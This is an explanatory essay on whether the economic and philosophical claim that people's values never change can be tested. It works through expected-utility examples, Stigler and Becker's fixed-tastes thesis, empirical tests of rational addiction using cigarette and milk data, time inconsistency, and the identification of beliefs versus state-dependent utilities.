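# Can We Test the Claim That an Agent's Values Never Change?

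## What is the difference between a change of belief and a change of values?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to what the agent believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard theory uses probabilities to represent how likely the agent thinks various things are, and utilities to represent how much the agent wants various outcomes. Choices depend on both, so when a person starts choosing differently, either may have changed. Someone who gives up meat may have learned something about farms, or may have come to care about animals in a new way.

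Some economists and philosophers hold that an agent's values never change. They attribute any apparent change in values to new beliefs or new circumstances, such as a higher price or a smaller income. This report calls their view the value-stability claim, though economists usually write "tastes" where philosophers write "values". *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes the claim as part of the standard model of rational choice in economics and political science. *What to Do about Preference Change?* (Hargreaves Heap, 2024) criticizes economists for largely ignoring preference change, which it calls a "blind spot". Whether any observation could show the claim to be false depends first on how we distinguish beliefs from values.

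### A choice with numbers

Leonard Savage, a statistician, published the best-known version of the theory in 1954. He described a decision in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the agent can choose. States are features of the world that the agent does not control and may be unsure about. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, given the act and the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that this keeps belief and desire neatly apart, since the agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. Its example is a walk with or without an umbrella, to which we can add some invented utilities:

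| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable: 10 | miserable and wet: 0 |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable: 7 | comfortable: 7 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each one weighted by the probability of the state in question:

EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Say the walker gives rain a probability of 0.2. Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so a walker who maximises expected utility leaves it at home.

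If the walker sees dark clouds and raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.4, going without the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. That is less than 7, so the walker takes the umbrella. A change in utility can have the same effect. If the probability of rain is still 0.2 but the walker has come to detest being wet, so that the utility of a wet walk has dropped from 0 to −10, going without is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and the walker again takes the umbrella. A neighbour at the window sees the same thing in both cases, and the expected utilities are also the same.

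A utility of −10 has meaning only relative to the agent's other utilities, because the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every utility, or doubling them all, would make no difference to the agent. What matters is the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which can be measured with gambles. At the start, the walker would be indifferent between the umbrella walk for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the very comfortable walk and a 30% chance of the wet one. After the change of values, the gamble would need an 85% chance of the very comfortable walk. If the walker had seen dark clouds instead, the figure would have stayed at 70%. The two changes therefore differ in substance, but an observer who saw only the umbrella choice could explain it with many different pairs of probabilities and utilities.

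Strictly speaking, an agent's values are utilities over outcomes described in every respect that matters to the agent. Suppose someone loves lemonade on hot days and dislikes it on cold ones. Their values don't change when the weather does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "lemonade in hot weather" as the outcome, and the utility of that outcome stays the same.

### Conditioning

The walker's jump from 0.2 to 0.4 need not be arbitrary. Decision theorists usually expect an agent to revise its probabilities by conditioning. When the agent learns only that E is true, its new probability for any hypothesis H should equal its old probability of H given E.

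P_new(H) = P_old(H given E) = P_old(E given H) × P_old(H) / P_old(E)

The last step is to apply Bayes's theorem. Suppose the walker thought that dark clouds appear before 80% of rainy walks and 30% of dry ones. The probability of clouds was then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of rain given clouds was 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4. The walker's old opinions already implied this new figure. The calculation doesn't use utilities, so conditioning can change which act looks best but not the walker's values.

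In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) sets out three models. In the first, every change of preference comes from conditioning on new information, while the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires stay the same. The second also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change, and the third allows fundamental desires to change as well. Someone who holds that values never change can accept either of the first two models, because fundamental desires stay fixed in both.

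### Fundamental and derived preferences

In *Preference Change*, a short philosophical introduction to the subject, Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) ask the reader to imagine holding a lottery ticket in each hand and choosing between them. At first there is no reason to prefer either. Then the reader learns that the winning number is 12345, the number on the left-hand ticket. The probability that this ticket wins rises from 0.001% to near certainty, and anyone would now want it badly, even though their desire to win hasn't changed.

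The preference for the left-hand ticket is a derived preference because it rests on a belief about what the ticket leads to and a preference for winning. The preference for winning may itself derive from a preference for the things money buys. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that if we keep asking for reasons, we eventually reach a preference that has no further reason behind it, such as simply liking the smell of old books better than perfume. A preference is fundamental if it does not derive from other preferences together with beliefs.

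In Savage's framework, fundamental preferences are easy to tell from derived ones, because preferences over acts derive from preferences over outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory has no such division. His agents have both beliefs and desires about propositions, and a single scale of desirability covers acts and everything else. Strohmaier and Messerli therefore look to the structure of the agent's mind. They call a preference fundamental if no other preference, combined with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. Which preferences are fundamental can vary between people. One believer wants above all to do good, and obeys God because he believes God commands what is good. Another wants above all to obey God, and does good for that reason.

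The value-stability claim is about fundamental preferences, so it would have no subject if they didn't exist. Bradley has raised doubts about whether they do, arguing that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, and that wealth loses its appeal if it makes other people envious enough to kill. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a preference can be fundamental now and still give way in other circumstances. They add that if every preference rested on another one, the chain would either go on forever, which a finite mind could not store, or circle back on itself. Their objection to the circle seems to me less secure than their objection to the infinite chain, since people's reasons often do support each other. They acknowledge that Gilbert Harman took a different view of circular justification.

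Whether a new choice reflects a change of values or only a change of belief depends on whether the agent's old values, combined with its new beliefs, would have recommended that choice. Checking whether the agent learned something just before the change is not enough, as another example from Strohmaier and Messerli shows. An outgoing person who loves social events gets a letter saying that a loved one has died, and afterwards has no wish to go out. The news caused the change, but nothing the person wanted before, combined with the news, is a reason to prefer staying in. If the person had only ever gone to parties to see the friend who has now died, the letter would justify staying at home, and their values would be unchanged.

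A defender of fixed values can still dispute the example of the letter, because the story doesn't rule out another explanation. Perhaps the mourner always disliked pain, and parties have become painful. In that case the letter changed the mourner's circumstances, and the taste for company depended on a more fundamental preference for avoiding pain.

Dietrich and List offer more cases of the same sort: a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes himself to charity, a workaholic whose priorities shift after an illness, and a person whose desires change as their body ages. They also propose a mechanism. Any option has many features, but only some of them matter to a given agent at a given time. A casual wine drinker may know which wines are oaky and not care, then later start to care. No belief has to change for this to happen. A feature can also stop mattering, as when a poor person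 grows rich and stops caring about poverty while remembering every fact about it, which is hard to reproduce with ordinary learning.

I find the wine case more persuasive than the plane crash. Nearly dying gives someone a very good reason to revise their estimate of how many years they have left, and because the businessman is imaginary, nobody has checked what he believed before and after the crash.

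### How strong is the claim?

People who defend fixed values do not all make the same claim. The most modest factual claim is that one particular person has the same values throughout life, whatever anyone else's may be. A single clear case of a person whose values had changed would refute the claim that this is true of everyone.

A bolder version adds that everybody's values are alike. The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, write that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will be there next year. This sticks its neck out further. Two people with the same beliefs, incomes and opportunities who made different choices would count against it, with no need to follow either of them over time. (The words "capriciously" and "importantly"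 do leave some room for manoeuvre.)

Theorists may also be advised to assume fixed values because the assumption is useful. Stigler and Becker say that their central task is to establish that one "may usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people", and that economists should choose between the rival views by their "comparative analytical productivities". They complain that an economist who says "tastes changed" has stopped looking for an explanation, while one who refuses to say it will keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, including less obvious ones, such as the practice that makes music more rewarding to an experienced listener.

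The same paper contains both the factual claim and the advice, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Stigler and Becker admit that it is easy to list things their hypothesis cannot yet explain, such as inflation, and they are not much troubled by this. That is quite reasonable for a research programme, which is judged by how well it does against its competitors. The programme could be worth following even if values do drift, provided that they drift slowly or that nobody has a good theory of how they drift. But a productive assumption can be false, and a long list of successful models would not show that the mourner's values stayed the same after the letter.

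### Testing and joint hypotheses

A claim is testable if it rules out some observation that a person could make. Scientific claims rarely do this on their own. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Newton's laws, which yield no predictions about the solar system until somebody adds which bodies it contains, where they are and how heavy they are. The prediction follows from the laws and these added assumptions together, which form a joint hypothesis. If the prediction fails, some part of the joint hypothesis is false, but we can't tell which part by logic alone.

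Back to the walker, who left the umbrella at home yesterday. To predict the same choice today, we need all of the following:

- the walker's values are the same as yesterday;
- the walker still gives rain a probability of 0.2;
- the circumstances are the same (nobody has borrowed the raincoat, say);
- the walker maximises expected utility.

The walker takes the umbrella, so at least one item on the list is false, and a defender of fixed values will naturally say it is the probability. To conclude that it is the values instead, we need independent evidence for the other three items. To check the probability, we could show the walker a forecast of 20%, ask how likely rain seems, or offer a bet on it. But we would have to assume, respectively, that the walker trusts the forecast, answers honestly, or cares as much about money in the rain as in the sun.

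None of this makes the value-stability claim untestable. A claim is untestable only if, whatever we observe, we could keep it by making some acceptable change to our other assumptions. Whether that is true here depends largely on which changes we are willing to accept.

### What is a preference, anyway?

Whether we may ask the walker anything depends on an older dispute about what preferences are. Behaviourists regard preferences and beliefs as constructs that re-describe behaviour, so saying that the walker prefers to carry an umbrella summarises what the walker does, or would do, when given the choice. Mentalists regard preferences as real states of mind that cause choices and that, like electrons, we cannot observe directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists are mentalists, while economists have traditionally distrusted talk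 of beliefs and desires that goes beyond what behaviour reveals. Economists call behaviourism about preference "revealed preference theory", though some people who use the name only want to restrict the evidence to behaviour.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer held in 2008 that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that these are separate claims. An archaeologist has only pots and ruins as evidence, but the theory is about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could use only choice data and still think the data are evidence of something in the chooser's head.

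Their main example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the biggest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When the large apple is missing, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone produces both choices, because the guest takes the medium apple over the small one in the first case but not in the second. The guest may care about not taking the largest apple on offer, may be following a rule of politeness that overrides what they want, or may be after the host's approval. Dietrich and List think there can be a fact about which explanation is right even if all of them fit the choices. The explanations involve different processes in the guest's mind, and an honest guest would answer questions differently depending on which was true.

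In the umbrella example, a strict behaviourist can say that the walker's values changed, as long as some possible choice would come out differently than if only the forecast had changed. The gamble with known odds is such a choice, because the walker would need an 85% chance of the good walk to accept it if their values had changed, but 70% if only the forecast had. If no possible choice separated the two explanations, the behaviourist would have to conclude that there was no fact about which was correct, and that "values never change" was a convention for writing models. A mentalist would look for other evidence.

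That evidence includes what people say about themselves and what happens in their brains. Strohmaier and Messerli use it to argue that it would be surprising if fundamental preferences never changed, since heroin, brain damage and growing up all affect the neural machinery behind our preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer's rule excludes this argument. Even a mentalist should treat it with some care, because a brain injury may change a person's beliefs as well as their values. A mourner's remark that "I just don't enjoy parties any more" is evidence of changed values only if people can distinguish by introspection a change in what they want from a change in what they expect.

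## How can fixed tastes explain changing behaviour?

People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in the listener's tastes, and most people would agree with him. Stigler and Becker built their case on examples like this. They took four kinds of behaviour that people commonly explain by changing tastes (addiction, habit, advertising and fashion) and tried to explain each with tastes that don't change.

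Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis of fixed tastes permits no direct proof because it is "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic". They offered a "proof by accomplishment" instead. To succeed, they have to explain changing behaviour with fixed tastes, and they have to get more useful predictions from fixed tastes than anyone gets from changing ones. A story that merely fits the facts does little to meet the second requirement, which compares the "analytical productivities" of the two approaches.

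### Learning to enjoy music

In ordinary consumer theory, people get utility directly from the goods they buy. Stigler and Becker treat the household more like a small workshop. It combines bought goods with its own time and skill to make what they call commodities, which are the things it ultimately wants. Nobody sells these commodities, but each one costs something to make, and that cost is its shadow price. For music they write:

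U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

M is music appreciation and Z is everything else the household makes. Appreciation depends on t, the time spent listening, and on S, the listener's music capital, meaning the training and experience that help someone get more out of an hour of music. Education and past appreciation increase S. The function U stays the same throughout.

As an invented example, suppose that M = S × t and that an hour of the listener's time is worth $20. A beginner with S = 1 gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so a unit costs $20. After some years of concerts, S has risen to 2, so an hour yields two units and each costs $10. The listener now consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper.

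A listener can gain more appreciation without spending more hours on music, because each hour now produces more of it. Whether the hours rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount people want responds to the price. If the elasticity is 2, halving the price quadruples appreciation, and the listener needs twice as many hours. If it is 0.5, appreciation rises by only 41%, and the hours fall by 29%. So exposure is more likely to increase the time people spend on music when their demand for appreciation is elastic, a result that Stigler and Becker expected many readers to find surprising.

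The example leaves out that listening at twenty also builds skill for the next fifty years, so an hour of listening is partly an investment. The return shrinks as the listener has fewer years left, and an old listener may let the skill decline. Stigler and Becker infer that people's attachment to music may grow faster in youth than in old age. Someone who says only that exposure changes tastes has no reason to expect this.

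They point out that one could also say an extra hour of music now gives the listener more utility than it used to. They still count the listener's tastes as fixed, because the utility of appreciation itself hasn't changed. Nobody can observe appreciation directly, which is one reason critics call explanations like this empty.

### Heroin

The same reasoning applies in reverse to heroin. The user makes the commodity "euphoria" out of heroin, and past euphoria reduces the user's stock of "euphoric capital". Suppose the stock falls by half, so that the same dose gives half as much euphoria and a unit of euphoria costs twice as much. If the elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5, the user consumes 29% less euphoria but needs 41% more heroin. If the elasticity is 2, euphoria falls by 75% and heroin use falls by half.

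With inelastic demand, an addict can take more and more of a drug while enjoying it less and less, even though the desire for euphoria never changes. This is probably the paper's most impressive result, because two well-known features of addiction follow from a fixed utility function and a few plain assumptions. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand is the cause of addiction, though others had taken it to be an effect.

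Some of the theory's implications can be tested. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' use relatively little and mostly leave them with less money, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good should reduce its use much more. A less comfortable implication is that someone who correctly foresaw all the effects of heroin and took it anyway would be worse off if the police prevented it.

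"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" acknowledges a gap in its account and welcomes an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. If everyone's tastes are alike, the difference has to come from prices, incomes or some kind of capital, and the paper doesn't say which.

### Fashion, advertising and habit

Fashions look like the worst case for fixed tastes, since people who once wanted a bustle now wouldn't be seen in one. Stigler and Becker reply that the commodity behind fashion is social distinction, and that people want it as much as they ever did. A person's distinction is the sum of two parts:

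R = D + h

Here D comes from the person's social environment and h from the person's own efforts, such as dressing well or taking up a prestigious occupation. Distinction is scarce, so when the neighbours adopt a new style, D falls for everyone else, who must then do more to keep the distinction they had. They buy the new style because they want distinction, which is also why they bought the old one.

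If this model is right, fashion should concentrate on visible goods that don't last long, so there should be more of it in furniture than in houses, and none in automobile pistons. A rise in everyone's income should increase a person's spending on fashion by more than a rise in that person's income alone, because the neighbours are spending more too. Stigler and Becker therefore expect rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than poor ones. They don't test these predictions, and the model is better at explaining why people follow fashions than why skirts get shorter in one decade and longer in the next.

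Beliefs matter most in advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith held that advertising's central function is to create desires. Stigler and Becker think that it supplies knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do. If an advertisement persuades someone that a necklace brings twice as much prestige as they had thought, then each unit of prestige now costs half as much, and they may buy more necklaces with no change in how much they want prestige. This stretches the word "price" a good deal, because a false advertisement makes prestige seem cheaper without making it any cheaper. In terms of the umbrella example, the advertisement has changed the buyer's probabilities.

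Habit seems to raise the opposite problem. Stigler and Becker concede that if people behave in the same way while prices and incomes change, this "might contradict" their approach. They answer that looking for a better deal has a cost. Suppose a search costs $5, the item costs about $10, and with each purchase the price a shopper has found gets 1% worse relative to the best on offer. By their formula, it is cheapest to search once every ten purchases, and between searches the shopper will seem to be buying out of habit. Older people also have fewer years to benefit from learning new ways, so they should adapt less than the young to a permanent change, even if both want the same things.

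Changes in belief explain only some of these changes in behaviour. The music lover has gained skill, the heroin user has lost the capacity for euphoria, and the follower of fashion has better-dressed neighbours. None of them needs to have changed their mind about anything. Most of the explanation lies in their circumstances, which here include facts about the person's own brain and body.

Stigler and Becker explain changes in behaviour by prices and incomes because they think tastes have "endless degrees of freedom": an economist who can change them at will can explain anything. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained, since people must buy less of a good when its price rises. This is an advantage only if somebody measures the prices. The shadow price of euphoria is not published anywhere, and the best-known attempts to test the approach have used the price of cigarettes.

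### Rational addiction

In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the sketch of addiction into a full theory, known as rational addiction. As Gruber and Koszegi (2000) describe it in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a smoker's utility depends on current smoking and on a stock of past smoking. Each cigarette adds to the stock, which fades over time. A larger stock makes the next cigarette more rewarding (reinforcement) but lowers the smoker's overall utility (tolerance). The utility function never changes, and the smoker knows all this and plans accordingly.

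Expectations matter much more for the smoker than for the music lover. If the government announces a higher cigarette tax for next year, the smoker expects to smoke less then. A large stock makes cigarettes more rewarding, but this is worth less to someone who will smoke fewer of them, and the stock does as much damage as before. The smoker therefore has less reason to build it up and cuts down before the tax rises. A person whose smoking depends only on habit and today's price would not cut down until the tax rose.

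The prediction therefore separates smokers who look ahead from those who don't, but it is much less clear that it separates fixed values from changing ones. A smoker who believes that every cigarette will change what they want later, and who plans for that change, would also respond to next year's tax. The same equations would describe this smoker and one whose values are fixed. Even defenders of the theory sometimes describe preferences as changing. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, write that reinforcement "describes the effect of past choices on current preferences".

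### The first cigarette test

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested the theory on cigarette sales in the American states between 1955 and 1985. They estimated an equation of roughly this form:

smoking this year = constant + a × smoking last year + b × price this year + c × smoking next year

If people smoke out of habit alone, a should be positive and c should be zero. If they look ahead, c should be positive too. Next year's smoking can't cause this year's, and the two may share hidden causes, so Becker and colleagues used past and future prices and taxes to isolate the variation that came from prices. They found that lower past and future prices went with more smoking now, as the theory requires. Smoking also responded almost twice as strongly to a price change in the long run as in the short run, which makes sense if a habit takes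 time to wear off.

When Gruber and Koszegi repeated the exercise with data up to 1997, they got a similar pattern, with c about a third as large as a. In the simplest version of the theory, where the stock of past smoking lasts only a year, c divided by a should equal the weight that people give to next year's utility compared with this year's. A weight of one third would mean that smokers discount the future at 200% a year, which fits poorly with the theory's assumption that they look ahead.

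Gruber and Koszegi also objected that most smokers could not have known next year's tax, because states had enacted only 8 of the 160 cigarette tax changes they traced from 1973 to 1996 as much as a year ahead. Their other objection was that the pattern could arise without foresight. If people in some states are gradually losing their taste for cigarettes, legislators or tobacco companies may respond to falling sales by raising taxes or prices. High prices next year will then go with low smoking this year, because the fall in smoking caused the rise in price.

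To check this, they let each state have its own trend in smoking. The estimated effect of future prices shrank below its standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty), and the estimated effect of future taxes was positive, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The effect of current prices persisted. So the original test could have ruled out shortsighted habit if nothing else had been changing, but it could not rule out a slow drift in tastes, the kind of explanation Stigler and Becker wanted to avoid.

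### Milk

In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard test for rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges, which nobody thinks are addictive. The results indicated that all three were rationally addictive. According to Dragone and Raggi, Canadian milk even looked more addictive than Canadian cigarettes.

The likely reason is that a country's milk consumption is fairly stable from year to year, for reasons such as the number of children and what people are used to eating for breakfast. Next year's consumption therefore predicts this year's rather well, and under the theory this counts as evidence of foresight. Auld and Grootendorst confirmed with simulations that false positives are likely when consumption changes slowly, and also when even a little of the variation in prices is a response to demand. They concluded that such data will often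 be insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from persistence.

Dragone and Raggi defended the theory and blamed the equation used to test it. The version that includes next year's consumption gives only a condition that must hold between neighbouring years. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy it, and all but one eventually diverge. They estimated an equation for the one stable path. This equation contains last year's consumption and the prices of last year, this year and next year, but not next year's consumption. If people look ahead, next year's price should affect what they consume this year.

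They applied their equation to the same Canadian data. Their estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

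Only cigarettes have a statistically significant effect in the last column, and Dragone and Raggi conclude that only cigarettes are rationally addictive.

This is a real improvement, but milk does not fail the test by much. The estimated effect of next year's milk price is twice as large as the one for cigarettes and lies 1.7 standard errors from zero, so milk may fail only because the estimate is imprecise. The effect also has the opposite sign, but Dragone and Raggi accept an effect in either direction as evidence of foresight, since people who expect a price rise might stock up, though people do not stock up on milk for a year. A test that allows both signs is easier to pass than one that requires consumption to fall.

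They support the method with simulations, in which they correctly found no foresight in consumption series generated without it. But these series were 500 periods long, and the equation had the same form as the processes that generated them. The Canadian series cover fewer than fifty years, and nobody knows what process generated them. If the equation is right, the cigarette result is evidence against shortsighted habit, but weaker evidence against drifting tastes, because Canadian governments may have raised cigarette taxes when smoking was already declining.

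### Taxes announced in advance

Gruber and Koszegi designed a better test. A state often passes a cigarette tax some months before it takes effect, so smokers can know about the price rise before it happens. In 68 of the 160 tax changes, at least a full month separated the two dates. Long-run trends in taste should matter little over such a short time.

Sales figures were useless for this purpose because people hoarded cigarettes before a tax increase. In November 1988 California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then dropped back to about 6. Gruber and Koszegi needed to know how much people smoked, so they used American birth certificates, which since 1989 have recorded in most states whether the mother smoked and how much. This gave them data on about 4 million births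 a year.

Mothers smoked less once a state had enacted a cigarette tax, even before it took effect. When Gruber and Koszegi allowed for separate trends in each state, the effect was about 80% of its original size. They also checked whether shops had raised their prices early. In Alaska, which enacted a 70-cent tax increase in May 1997 to begin in October, the price rose by only 4 cents in the third quarter and by 88 cents in the fourth.

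Women who have just given birth are not typical smokers, and some may have become less willing to admit to smoking once the tax was in the news. The test is still much stronger than the earlier one. It is good evidence, at least for this group, that smoking is not purely a shortsighted habit. A slow decline in the taste for cigarettes also would not explain why smoking fell in those particular months.

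Gruber and Koszegi then showed that the result does not favour Becker and Murphy over another rival. Their alternative smokers give extra weight to the present. At any moment, such a smoker maximises

utility now + β × (discounted sum of all later utilities)

where β is less than 1. Say that β is 0.7, that tomorrow's cigarette would give 8 units of pleasure, and that it would do 10 units of harm the day after, with no other discounting. Viewed from today, both are in the future and count for 5.6 and 7, so the smoker plans to abstain. Tomorrow the pleasure counts in full. It is now 8 against 7, and the smoker lights up. The information is the same on both days, but the ranking has reversed, and economists call this time inconsistency.

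People like this also cut down before a tax rise if the good is addictive enough. They too expect to smoke less later, which makes smoking now less worthwhile. This holds whether they foresee their lapses or naively believe they will stick to their plans. The test with announced taxes therefore can't distinguish them from rational addicts.

The smoker ranks the same dated outcomes differently on the two days, so the smoker's values seem to have changed. Stigler and Becker would have had to agree. They complained of theories in which the taste for consumption in 1984 keeps shifting upward as 1984 gets closer, and they held that stable tastes, consistently applied, rule out any discounting of the future. Becker and Murphy's theory gave up this strict view. Its smokers discount the future, but at a constant rate, which never leads them to reverse a plan.

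Gruber and Koszegi describe a finer test that might tell the two kinds of smoker apart. It compares the response to a price change one period ahead with the response to a change two periods ahead. They had too little data to use it. Even when they pooled all the months of warning, one version of their estimate was only 2.3 times its standard error. Dragone and Raggi say that no sharp test of this kind is possible, because the two theories have solutions of the same form.

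Other evidence may help where prices don't. Gruber and Koszegi cite a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked. Of the 56% who said they would not be smoking in five years, only 31% had quit by then. We would expect this result from naive time-inconsistent smokers, but also from teenagers with fixed values who have no idea how hard it is to stop, which makes the survey less useful for our question. When discussing adults who repeatedly try to quit, Gruber and Koszegi consider whether smokers are still learning, but find it implausible that anyone learns so slowly.

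Another test is how taxes affect smokers' welfare. If smokers are rational addicts, a higher tax should make them worse off, since it charges them more for something they had good reason to buy. Time-inconsistent smokers might welcome the tax, as some people welcome a bet with friends that they will quit. Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, compared these predictions with almost twenty years of British data on self-reported psychological well-being. Tax increases were associated with higher well-being among smokers, according to *New research finds evidence that tobacco tax increases can improve smokers’ well-being*, an announcement by Frontier Economics, the consultancy where Leicester works.

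If the finding is sound, it provides a kind of evidence against rational addiction that the price tests could not. But it relies on people's reports of how they feel, which economists who accept only choices as evidence would reject.

### How much change in taste do the data require?

All these tests start from a particular theory of how smokers behave. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues began with fewer assumptions. They looked for the smallest change in tastes that would make a consumer's purchases consistent with maximising utility at the prices the consumer faced.

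The method builds on revealed preference. Suppose a consumer buys 10 packs of cigarettes at $5 each in the first year and spends $50 on everything else. In the second year, cigarettes cost $4, other prices are unchanged, and the consumer buys 5 packs and spends $75 on everything else. The consumer spent $100 in the first year and could have bought the second year's basket for the same amount, but chose not to. In the second year, the consumer spent $95, when the first year's basket would have cost only $90. If more is better, no fixed utility function over cigarettes and other goods could produce both choices.

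The choices in the two years are consistent only if a pack was worth at least $1 less to the consumer in the second year. With a drop of exactly $1, the consumer acts as though cigarettes still cost $5, and both baskets lie on the same budget. If the smallest drop needed had been zero, prices alone could have explained the change in behaviour.

The measured change in tastes can easily be zero. Suppose the price had risen from $5 to $6, and the consumer had gone from 10 packs to 2 and spent $88 on everything else. The first basket would now cost $110, more than the $100 the consumer spends, so the choices are consistent with fixed tastes despite the steep fall in smoking. The consumer may have come to hate cigarettes, but the price rise alone could explain the change. The method therefore gives a lower bound on how far tastes have moved, and the bound is weakest when prices and consumption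 move in opposite directions, as they did for tobacco.

Adams and colleagues used the method to ask how much of the fall in tobacco consumption was due to tobacco's rising relative price, and whether the answer varied between social groups. *The effect of taxes and information on the demand for smoking*, an outline of the work on a University of British Columbia blog, describes their study of cigarette demand in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. Their analysis allowed for unrecorded differences between consumers and for the fact that nobody can buy less than zero tobacco. They found statistically significant differences between education levels in how much people were willing to pay for a little more tobacco.

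That is a problem for anyone who thinks all consumers have the same fixed utility function for the goods on sale and differ only in the prices they face and the money they have. Stigler and Becker can reply more easily, because their fixed tastes are for commodities, such as relaxation, that smokers use tobacco to produce. Better-educated people may have known more about what cigarettes do to the lungs. A smoker who has just learned that smoking causes cancer and a smoker who has stopped enjoying tobacco could both value a pack at $1 less than before, and a method that uses only prices and purchases would assign them the same change in taste.

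## Can choices made at one time reveal beliefs and values separately?

An observer can learn fairly little about a smoker from prices and purchases. Suppose instead that the observer could offer a person every possible bet on a single afternoon and record all the answers. The observer still could not tell how much the person's choices come from beliefs and how much from values, because a choice depends on the two multiplied together.

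### Probability times utility

Suppose a person could win a prize in either of two states. Each state has a probability of 0.5, and in each the prize has a utility of 4 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. In each state, the prize contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the person's expected utility. These contributions are the weights that determine the person's choices. Because the weights are equal, the person doesn't mind which state a ticket for the prize pays out in.

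Some time later, the person's choices reveal weights of 3 and 1. The new weights have more than one possible explanation:

| | Probabilities | Utility of the prize | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| After, if beliefs changed | 0.75 and 0.25 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 1 |
| After, if values changed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with utilities of 5 and 2.5 also give weights of 3 and 1, so the probabilities and the utilities can both be unequal.

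In general, we can replace the probabilities P with any others, P', that give every state some chance, as long as we adjust the utility of each prize x in each state s to match:

u'(s,x) = u(s,x) × P(s) / P'(s)

Multiplying both sides by P'(s) shows that the weights stay the same, so every act keeps its expected utility and the person makes the same choices. Economists say that the data identify a person's beliefs if only one assignment of probabilities fits, but here any number of them fit.

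The adjusted utilities are state-dependent, meaning the same prize is worth different amounts in different states. This is often true of real people's utilities too. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness but may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the insurance, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery, since 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she may get more out of money if he is well. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her then, her indifference implies that she gives him only a 50% chance.

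### Savage's assumption

Savage's theorem derives a unique probability from a person's choices by comparing bets that have the same prize. On this theory, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows thinks rain is more probable. One of Savage's axioms requires a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Another requires that the size of the prize not affect whether they prefer to bet on rain or on snow.

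If a person's preferences obey all of Savage's axioms, they can be represented by a probability function and a utility function that is the same in every state, and only one probability function will do. If we let the utility function vary between states, the formula above gives as many other probability functions as we like. The axioms therefore allow us to treat the person's utilities as independent of the state, but they don't show that the utilities are.

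Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 in the other. An agent is indifferent between winning $1 in the first state and $1 in the second. If dollars have the same utility in both states, the agent thinks the states equally likely. But the agent must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, since each is worth a dollar. If yen have the same utility in both states, the agent thinks the first state is twice as likely as the second. The bets in dollars and the bets in yen each satisfy Savage's axioms, so the probabilities we attribute to the agent depend on which currency we treat as having constant utility.

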